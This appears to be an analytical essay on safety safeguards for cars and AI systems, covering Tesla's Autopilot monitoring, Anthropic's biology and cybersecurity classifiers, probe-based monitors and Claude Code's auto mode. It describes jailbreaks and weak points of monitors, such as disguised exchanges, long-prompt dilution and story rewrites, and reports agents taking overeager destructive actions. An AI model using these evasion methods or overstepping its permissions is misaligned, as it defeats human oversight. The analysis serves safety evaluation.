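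Other evidence weakens Musk's explanation but does not disprove it. General Motors was already selling a Cadillac that tracked the driver's eyes. Tesla had put a camera inside the Model 3 by 2017 without explaining its purpose, according to SlashGear's *Smarter Autopilot Attention Tracking Reportedly Vetoed By Tesla Execs*. Electrek reports that Tesla now uses the cabin camera to track drivers' eyes, though the technology may have improved since 2018. In 2018, Tesla used a sensor that detected small movements of the steering wheel, which a driver could satisfy with a quick touch. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had found that this method did not effectively keep drivers engaged.

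Tesla also told Engadget that people driving a Tesla "equipped with Autopilot hardware" were 3.7 times less likely to be in a fatal accident. The figure compares cars that have the hardware, whether or not anyone is using it, with some other group of cars. It doesn't show whether eye tracking would have saved more lives.

In May 2018 Musk told analysts that the driver in a serious Autopilot accident was almost always an experienced user who had got too used to the system. This implied that experienced drivers most needed the hands-on-wheel alerts. Yet around the start of 2023 he agreed with a Twitter user who wanted Tesla to drop those alerts for people who had driven more than 10,000 miles with Full Self-Driving. *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023) reports that the regulator looked into the plan.

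### The recall, the review and the verdict

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and, unlike the NTSB, can act against defects. It examined 956 reported Tesla crashes and set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Drivers had at least five seconds to react in 78 crashes, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a "weak driver engagement system" with permissive automation, and that foreseeable misuse appeared to play a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

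Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, conceding that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". According to Teslarati, the remedy was a software update that added warnings and suspended Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

In April 2024 NHTSA began reviewing whether the update worked. It had found 20 relevant crashes involving updated cars, and its own preliminary tests had raised concerns. Tesla had also said that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Because inattentive drivers can decline that part, it will mostly protect people who were already careful. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 98.8% of the recalled cars, calculated from the totals in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report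 23V838* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure whether drivers were paying attention.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A driver using Autopilot was reaching for a phone he had dropped when his car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator, and said it would appeal. The verdict concerned Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings, and did not establish why executives had turned down better sensors years earlier.

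### Phones and sleeping drivers in 2026

Tesla has since moved towards allowing drivers to pay less attention. In November 2025 Musk told shareholders that it was almost comfortable letting people text and drive. When someone asked him a month later whether the latest version of Full Self-Driving allowed this, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts pointed out that texting while driving is illegal.

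Musk argues that people text anyway and that it is better for them to do it while the software is driving, according to *Is texting behind the wheel of a self-driving Tesla crazy?*. That could be true of drivers who would have texted regardless. Whether the policy saves lives depends on how many others start texting once Tesla allows it and how well the software drives without the driver's attention. Tesla still tells drivers they must be fully attentive.

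In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi urged the government to act, citing 43 videos found by NBC News that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. He asked whether the regulator had tested Tesla's monitoring when the driver wears sunglasses or a hat, or when something blocks the camera. The videos are a good reason to run those tests, though some may be staged and they can't establish how common sleeping is. The regulator was already investigating whether Full Self-Driving fails to warn drivers in poor visibility and why it breaks traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

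### What carries over to chatbots and agents

People supervising AI agents have nearly the same weakness as people supervising automated cars. Most of Claude Code's testers failed to stop a dangerous command even when shown a prompt, and Uber's operator had no prompt. People will probably watch an agent less closely if it works for hours without a mistake than if it makes mistakes often, so a company can't assume that human supervision will make up for a safeguard it has removed.

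Timing is a much easier problem for chatbots than for cars. A car keeps moving while its software checks for a false alarm, so any delay increases the danger. A chatbot can hold back its answer during the check, as GPT-5.6 Sol does, and the user only waits a little longer. Most agents can also wait before they delete a file or send a payment. Their makers therefore have less excuse than Uber for letting a doubtful action go ahead, although an agent defending a network against an attack may face a choice closer to Uber's.

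Automated driving differs most in what happens after someone is hurt. A crash has a time and place, and usually leaves a police report and electronic records. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) counts nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes by the regulator since 2016. The NTSB investigates separately and does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. These rules give companies less reason to withhold information, and the public gets the findings. In the Tempe investigation, Uber and Volvo staff served in the technical group, and Uber handed over detailed data. Investigators can also establish facts that favour the manufacturer. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports one such finding, from July 2026.

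The arrangement is limited because the Tempe report took 20 months and the board can only recommend changes. The board asked the regulator to require safety reports from companies testing self-driving cars. At the time, 16 companies had filed one voluntarily, while 62 held testing permits in California alone.

Most harms linked to chatbots get no comparable investigation. The public knows about Adam Raine's death mainly from his parents' lawsuit and OpenAI's replies, and the estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania comes from OpenAI. Such harms are also harder to investigate than crashes, because a suicide after months of conversation has many possible causes and no single moment of impact. But a chat transcript can be a fuller record than a car's data. Investigators could test whether restoring a safeguard improves a model's answers by giving it the same conversation,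 much as Volvo re-ran Herzberg's walk with its automatic braking switched on. The test would not establish whether the person would have lived.

Someone also has to check whether a repair worked. The regulator did this after Tesla's recall. In November 2026 it opened a similar review of Waymo's robotaxis, because most of their reported school-bus violations had happened after the company's software fix, according to CBT News. When OpenAI began sending distressed users to a faster model in October 2025, OpenAI itself gave the assurance that the model would handle them equally well.

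## When is it right to loosen a safeguard?

Some safeguards are too strict, and a company that loosens one of them is correcting a mistake. False positives do real damage. A patient who wants a blood test explained gets a worse answer, and an engineer securing a hospital's software has to manage without help. Loosening is worthwhile when

harmless requests freed × value of each > harmful requests let through × damage from each

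Suppose that loosening a classifier lets through 10,000 more harmless requests for every additional harmful one. The change is worthwhile if a harmful answer does less than 10,000 times as much damage as a harmless answer does good. Rude jokes easily meet that condition, but practical help with a biological weapon almost certainly does not.

Product teams can also argue that being free to loosen safeguards makes companies more careful at launch. A company that could never relax a safeguard would have a reason to start with a weak one, or to hold back the product until the safeguard was nearly perfect. A company that can relax it later can start with a strict safeguard, find out which harmless requests are being blocked, and let those through. Anthropic took this approach to biology with Fable 5.

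### Launching Fable 5 with biology blocked

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions because it had found the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and significantly help someone develop a weapon. In a launch statement quoted by HLTH (2026), a health-industry organisation, the company said its existing bioweapons safeguards were no longer sufficient, given its concern about "well-resourced malicious actors".

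A classifier can't easily separate dangerous biology from useful biology. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. If Anthropic had waited weeks or months for a more precise classifier before releasing its first Mythos model to the public, people with no interest in biology would have had to wait too. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, accepted that it would block some benign requests at first, because it wanted to release the model safely "as soon as we could", according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

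Anthropic met the release date, which was a product requirement, by making the product worse for some users instead of weakening the safeguard. In early data, at least 95% of sessions ran without any fallback. Nurses and biology students were probably overrepresented in the remaining sessions and would have met the fallback repeatedly.

Blocked biology questions went to Opus 4.8 at launch and to the newer Opus 5 by August. This fallback weakens the case for loosening the safeguard. If the weaker model already gives a decent answer, unblocking a harmless question gains the user only the difference in quality between the two models.

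Over several weeks Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that define what it should block, describing harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then wrote new training data to match the rules, retrained the classifier and, on 7 August, announced the 85% cut in biology fallbacks.

Anthropic first described the 85% as the fall in biology fallbacks across its products. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in September, describes it as the fall in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Professional research stayed blocked, so both descriptions can be true only if elementary questions made up nearly all the fallbacks at launch. That is plausible, and it would mean that the original classifier mostly blocked harmless questions, such as those about symptoms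 or homework.

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5 after the August change. Fable 5 therefore remained unsuitable for drug development, one of the uses Anthropic considers most valuable.

### Access for vetted professionals

A virologist and a terrorist may type the same question, so a better classifier can't solve the whole problem. Verified-access programmes add information about who is asking. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, offers biologists Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards for research. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by late August, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*.

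A parallel programme serves security workers, whose requests the general models mostly block. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access, so that a team can apply for the level its work requires. Mythos 5.2, the current version, is available only through the two programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI is also building a scheme for biologists. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company concedes that the standard safeguards "can create high friction" for legitimate researchers and says it considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before granting access.

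Vetting users can make it less risky to loosen a safeguard. Suppose one request in 100,000 from the general public is harmful, and vetting reduces that to one in 10 million (both figures are invented). The same looser classifier would then let through a hundredth as many harmful requests for each harmless one it unblocks. The reduction in harm is probably smaller, because a trained virologist with bad intentions can do far more with an answer than an amateur can.

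Anthropic faced a similar problem in September 2026, when it cut off researchers whom it suspected of work related to bioweapons. They had concealed their location and purpose, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. One reached Claude through US servers with an automatically generated account. Other requests came through a platform used by many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. A company therefore has to know who is using each account, not just which institution signed up. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

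Vetting also leaves some legitimate researchers, such as good scientists at small foreign laboratories, with the weaker model. Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when it came out, and OpenAI limits its scheme to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company.

### The downgrade users couldn't see

*Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that users could see when a biology or cybersecurity question had gone to a weaker model. Another safeguard sent some of users' requests about developing advanced AI to a weaker model without telling them. Anthropic had disclosed this, but in a 319-page system card.

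AI researchers found the passage within about a day and objected. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if the aim is to slow down AI that improves itself, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have access, because otherwise the leader pulls further ahead (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

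On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It said flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that developers whose software uses the model would get a reason for each refusal. But it kept the restriction. Its terms of service forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems, and it said it did not want to help foreign adversaries improve their chips. It also said the safeguard left "the vast majority" of coding and machine-learning work unaffected.

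A firm can choose how visible a safeguard is separately from how much it blocks. Because this one was hidden, a user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether Fable 5 was bad at the task or a weaker model had done it. Researchers comparing models might have tested the wrong one without knowing. Nobody could report a false positive either, so Anthropic didn't get the kind of complaints it was using to improve its other classifiers.

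One advantage of secrecy is that people trying to evade a block can't see when they have failed. But Anthropic showed users its biology blocks, even though evading those could have much worse consequences, so it is hard to see why AI development needed more secrecy.

The apology did not answer Howard's objection. A rule that stops customers from building rival systems protects Anthropic's business as well as national security, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each reason counted. Companies have commercial reasons to keep some safeguards strict and to loosen others.

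### Bing's turn limits

Microsoft loosened a much cruder safeguard in 2023. Microsoft (2023) described the new Bing, released that February, as "an AI-enhanced web search experience", but some people held long personal conversations with it. In one, it told a Washington Post journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry" (Prakash, 2023).

On 17 February Microsoft limited chats to five turns per session and 50 a day, where a turn is one question and one reply. "Very long chat sessions can confuse the underlying chat model", the company explained in a post quoted in Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?*. The limit applied regardless of what was said, so Microsoft could introduce it quickly, but it ended harmless conversations as well as disturbing ones.

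Microsoft said the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft limits Bing AI chatbot to just 5 messages per topic*. The 1% figure understates the limit's effect on users, because the limit also cut short chats of 10 or 20 messages.

Five days later, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 a day, with 100 a day to follow, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* reported that the company later allowed eight turns per session. Microsoft does not seem to have published how often Bing misbehaved at each session length, so outsiders can't tell whether it tested safety before each increase.

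Raising the limit in small steps was a sensible way to find out how often longer chats went wrong. If, hypothetically, one chat in 1,000 went wrong on its sixth turn, a review of 10,000 six-turn chats would have found about ten failures, and Microsoft probably had enough users to collect that many chats within days. Conversation length was also worth watching because ChatGPT's ban on helping with self-harm later proved least reliable in long conversations, though a five-turn limit would be far too short for someone in distress.

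### How to tell repair from erosion

A company can reduce the number of questions its classifier blocks by 85% either by making the classifier more accurate or by raising its threshold for blocking. In a hypothetical example, a classifier checks a million harmless biology questions and 100 harmful ones.

| Version | Harmless blocked | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Share of blocks that are correct |
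|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100,000 | 98 | 2 | 0.10% |
| Same classifier, higher threshold | 15,000 | 80 | 20 | 0.53% |
| Retrained classifier | 15,000 | 98 | 2 | 0.65% |

Ordinary users would like both changes equally. Both also increase the share of blocks that are correct, so a company that had only raised the threshold could truthfully say its safeguard had become more precise. But raising the threshold misses ten times as many harmful requests as before, while retraining misses no more than before.

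Anyone judging whether a company has repaired or weakened a safeguard needs to know how much harm got through before and after the change, and whether the safeguard now distinguishes harmful from harmless use more accurately. It also matters who made the decision and whether the company can reverse it.

| Question | Fable 5 and biology | Fable 5 and AI development | Bing's turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|
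| Did the company measure harm before and after? | It checked that the new classifier still "generally" fired, but its announcement gives no catch rate | It gave no figure | It seems to have published no figures |
| Did accuracy improve? | Yes, by Anthropic's account | No, only visibility changed | Not through the limit itself, though the model may have improved |
| Who decided? | Anthropic, with comments from outside experts | Anthropic, under public criticism | Microsoft |
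| Is it reversible? | Yes, except for answers already given | Yes, though trust would suffer | Yes, easily |

The biology change was probably a repair, because Anthropic would not have needed new rules and retraining if it had only wanted fewer blocks. But "generally" could mean a catch rate of 99% or 90%, and the difference matters when one dangerous answer could contribute to a catastrophe. The catch rate is easy to measure. Anthropic could run the same harmful test prompts through both versions. With 100 prompts, it would almost certainly detect a fall from 98% to 80%, and with about 600 it would usually detect a fall from 98% to 95%. OpenAI has published a catch rate for its own biology monitoring, so secrecy is a weak reason for Anthropic to omit one.

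A fair comparison of the safeguards before and after the August change would test both versions with jailbreak attempts as well as ordinary harmful prompts. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. Anthropic's safety margin offers some protection, since a minor jailbreak may get a user only as far as the harmless material inside the margin, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The August change narrowed that margin in biology.

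Bing's increases look like reasonable experiments with unpublished results. The AI-development case was hardly a loosening, because Anthropic changed what users could see with almost no change to what they could do.

A company can also reduce false positives by changing its definition of harm. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". Part of the reduction came from better accuracy, and part came from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, which the company had previously blocked. Anthropic did not say how much each contributed.

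That decision reversed a position the company had defended three months earlier. In June, researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several vulnerabilities. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic responded with a classifier that blocked the researchers' technique over 99% of the time but produced more false positives in routine coding. It also found that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that finding is right, the block had prevented very little harm while hindering people trying to fix their software, and lifting it was reasonable.

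The cybersecurity change also received more outside scrutiny than Anthropic has described for the biology change. A US government centre tested both the old and new classifiers in June. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations and reported that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. When asked to write code that exploits a vulnerability, Fable 5.1 still hands the request to a weaker model.

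## Can engineering make a safeguard cheap enough to keep, and show that it is running?

Engineers can make some safeguards use so little compute that running cost is no longer a good reason to drop them. Anthropic cut the compute overhead of its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from 23.7% in the 2025 version to about 1% in the 2026 version. But a safeguard also has to be running to protect anyone, and for 11 months Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 people, mostly outside contractors, chatted with its models to help train and test them.

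### What the 2025 version cost

Like Fable 5's biology classifier, a Constitutional Classifier learns from a written set of rules, called a "constitution". The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic uses a language model to generate example conversations from the rules and trains the classifier on those conversations.

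The 2025 version had one classifier for requests and another for answers. It cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It also raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The imaginary chatbot with 10 million exchanges a day would refuse about 38,000 more of them. The 2026 version's developers write that the refusals and the computing cost "limited the deployment viability" of the older system.

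### Reading the answer with the request

Testers found a weakness in the older design that more computing alone would not have fixed. They could disguise a harmful exchange so that neither the request nor the answer looked dangerous by itself. Anthropic therefore replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which reads the request and then checks the answer together with the request, in small batches of tokens, as the model writes it.

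The exchange classifier was harder to fool but cost about 50% more to run than the older pair, because it used a larger model to read the answers. A company worried about running costs might have kept the older, weaker pair.

### Using the expensive classifier less often

Anthropic reduced the cost with a cascade. A cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to an expensive classifier, which makes the decision. The average cost of an exchange is

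cost = s + e × m

where s is the price of the screening classifier, m is the price of the main classifier, and e is the share of exchanges passed on. Anthropic's screening classifier cost about a third as much as the main one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the main classifier costs 1 unit, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.43 units. Screening makes up 77% of that, because it covers every exchange.

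The screening classifier never refuses anything itself. Its false positives use some computing but don't deny anyone an answer, so Anthropic could set it to flag exchanges very readily. But a harmful exchange that the screen misses never reaches the main classifier. If the screen catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the main classifier catches 95% of those (invented figures), the two together catch only about 93% of all harmful exchanges.

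The exchange classifier cost 5.4 times as much as the complete cascade. Anthropic attributes a threefold saving to a newer main classifier and better software around it. The cascade itself therefore accounts for a saving of about 1.8-fold, somewhat less than the 2.3-fold the simple formula predicts. Eliminating the main classifier's cost would have cut the remaining total by only 23%, so any large further saving had to come from the screen.

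### A screen that reuses the model's own work

As a language model processes each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model normally uses them once and discards them. A linear probe is a very small classifier that reads these numbers and estimates whether the exchange is harmful:

pₜ = σ(wᵀψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ (psi) is the list of activations at token t from all the layers. The list w contains one weight for each activation, and wᵀψₜ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total up or down, and training sets both w and b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into pₜ, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, given everything up to token t. A total of 3 becomes 95%, and a total of −3 becomes 5%.

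The probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. For 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Anthropic changed the training in two ways to make such a simple classifier work. First, it averaged the totals over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger a flag. Second, it changed how much each token's error counts. The labels describe whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently, so ordinary training would push the probe to score innocent openings as harmful. Anthropic therefore weighted each token's error in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged total at that token. If z is −4 in the opening and 3 in the harmful part, each token in the harmful part counts about 1,100 times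 as much as one in the opening. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on the tokens with the highest averaged totals, which are the most likely to cause a false positive.

In the 2026 version, the probe screens everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

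The probe and the classifier work better together than alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Together they use about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, and about 29 times less than the older pair. They add about 1% overhead on Claude Opus 4, a large model. The percentage would be higher on a smaller model, because the separate classifier would use the same amount of compute while the model it protects would use less.

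### How much safer is it?

The table gives Anthropic's results for the four designs. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
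| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long "shadow deployment" in December 2025, a trial in which a classifier scores real traffic without affecting what users see. That rate would mean about 5,000 refusals a day on the imaginary chatbot. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but probes don't account for most of it. The older design refused only 0.073% of traffic when the company rebuilt it for these tests, and the cascade without a probe refused less than the final version. The developers also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists may get a disproportionate share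 of the false positives.

The evidence that the final version is stronger than the older pair is thin because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If it were only as strong, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and a gap as large as the one between them and the older pair would arise by chance about one time in 20. Anthropic also changed the test questions and reward scheme between rounds, which makes the comparison less reliable.

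The results also do not show that the final version is stronger than the cascade. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final version, and at the cascade's rate they would have found 1.7 on average.

In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no one found a universal jailbreak for the final version, meaning a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. That is encouraging, but the tests covered only weapons questions. Participants in Anthropic's reward programme had also failed to find a universal jailbreak for the cascade, and experts outside the programme then found one with substantial effort and automated tools. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, observes that Britain's AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

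The results support the more modest claim that the 2026 version is probably at least as strong as the 2025 version and costs far less to run. That weakens the case for a product veto based on cost.

### Probes at Google and Reflection AI

Google DeepMind reached a similar design for Gemini, aimed at cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every exchange with a second model of similar ability could double the running cost. Their system uses a probe and calls Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's result is uncertain. It cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made slightly fewer errors, though the margins of error overlap. The results informed a live deployment in Gemini.

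The two companies' systems are hard to compare directly. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a review of new research, notes that Google's probe reads one layer and only the user's input, while Anthropic's reads every layer and the answer as well. Cybersecurity is also a harder subject, because attackers and defenders ask similar questions.

Google's tests show that a probe, which takes little compute to run, can easily fail on traffic unlike its training data. One probe averaged its score over the whole prompt and missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, where hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens diluted the signal. A better design, which takes the highest average from any ten neighbouring tokens, missed only 3%, although Google had trained it on short prompts. It still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages and 42% of those that another model had rewritten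 as stories, compared with 14% and 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

Google built a product requirement into its formula for setting the threshold by weighting a percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a percentage point of missed attacks. But when attacks are rare, one missed attack still counts for far more than one false positive. If 10 million exchanges include 100 attacks, the formula gives missing one attack (one percentage point) the same weight as flagging 10,000 harmless requests (0.1 points).

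Reflection AI measured how much a probe slowed its large model, Beam, when users received each token only after the probe had scored it (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*). With 64 simultaneous users on four graphics chips, the probe reduced output by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose by a third, from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth chip reduced the loss to 0.6%, but output per chip fell by about 20%, because five chips now produced slightly less than four had without the probe. To make that arrangement economical, a company would have to share the extra chip among several copies of the model.

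The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long sessions with an AI agent, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that read the text. Each used a threshold set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe flagged only 0.56%. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because Alfano and colleagues trained it for this task and gave Kimi K3 only one attempt at each passage. On isolated requests, the general-purpose models did better than the probe when the thresholds allowed few false positives.

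OpenAI also uses a cascade for biology. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's screen checks whether an exchange concerns biology at all, whereas Anthropic's looks for signs of an attack. A topic filter is harder to fool with polite wording, but it sends all biology exchanges, including students' homework, to the more compute-intensive classifier.

### Replacing approval prompts

Approval prompts in coding agents use very little computing but a lot of human attention. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of them. That doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if only one in 100 were risky. Anthropic found better evidence of carelessness in its paid testers, who stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

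Many users had also removed the safeguard themselves. By summer 2026, 62% had either used the mode that skips all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. But when Claude presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time. People seem to use their judgement when an agent asks about something substantial, so a company could keep human approval for plans and automate the small decisions.

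One alternative is a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach. Anthropic's documentation presents it as a way to let Claude work within those limits without asking about each command. The limits hold even if the user is tired or the agent is persuasive. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic argues that safety should rest on such fixed limits and not only on prompts or the model's training.

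Sandboxes need a lot of upkeep because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation. They can also fail through the access they must allow to be useful. InfoQ reports that failures along permitted routes out of the sandbox led Anthropic to revise its designs. If an agent may upload files to an approved site, the network limit won't stop it from uploading the wrong ones.

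Auto mode, which replaced the prompts as Claude Code's default in August 2026, needs less upkeep. It lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without any check, since the user can review and undo the edits. Most other actions, such as running shell commands or fetching web pages, first go through a quick yes-or-no check. A slower check reasons through the case only if the quick one would block the action. Both checks receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence the decision.

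Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March:

| Check | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 simulated cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then slow check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the slow check cut false positives by a factor of 21 but let through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The quick check alone would have been impractical because in a session with 200 checked actions, it would wrongly block about 17, and auto mode returns to manual approval after 20 blocks. With both checks, the same session would have about one false positive, which usually causes little disruption because the agent looks for another way to do the task.

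The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a code change, for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Later tests gave better results. In the study with paid testers, the classifier still missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with simulated misbehaviour. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

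Auto mode fits the product's requirements much better than prompts did. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though those teams may have been more productive anyway. When Anthropic announced the new default, it stopped charging subscribers on most plans for the classifier's computing, which removed a reason to switch it off.

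### Eleven months with the classifiers off

Anthropic pays people, mostly through outside vendors, to chat with its models and rate the answers. In May 2025, it first released models with classifiers to block biological weapons content. From then until April 2026, the classifiers ran on none of the roughly 133 million exchanges on these human-feedback platforms. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what went wrong.

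The platforms' traffic carried a flag meant only for internal use. The flag turned off blocking, which can be legitimate when a company's staff need to see how a model behaves without safeguards. It also turned off logging, so the reviewers who might have noticed saw nothing from this traffic. The vast majority of the 50,000 people could hold open-ended conversations, and Anthropic concedes that someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

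This was an error and not a product veto, since there is no sign that anyone removed the classifiers to save money or time. But a misplaced flag lets through the people the classifiers were meant to stop, just as deliberate removal would.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the users had typed during those months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the model's defences. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 defence tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

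The review is reassuring but has two weaknesses. Sonnet 5 checked what people typed for danger, but Anthropic had built the exchange classifier because disguised requests can look harmless until someone reads the answers. Someone seeking a weapon would also have had good reason to apply for a job testing the defences, and staff read few of the testers' transcripts. If ten of the 378 had come from such a person, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten more than 40% of the time.

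Anthropic said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. It had published a risk report in February, while the gap was open, without considering the human-feedback platforms. The August report describes other failures that had gone unnoticed. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data had not worked for several generations of models, according to a passage quoted by thezvi.

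### How to notice a missing safeguard

The company needed to check whether the classifier was running everywhere it should. A better classifier would not have helped, because the flag bypassed it. A launch gate might not have helped either if its reviewers tested the model through the ordinary product.

The simplest is an inventory of traffic, listing every route by which anyone can reach a model and the safeguards that should apply to it. For each route, the company can then calculate

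coverage = exchanges scored by the classifier / exchanges answered by the model

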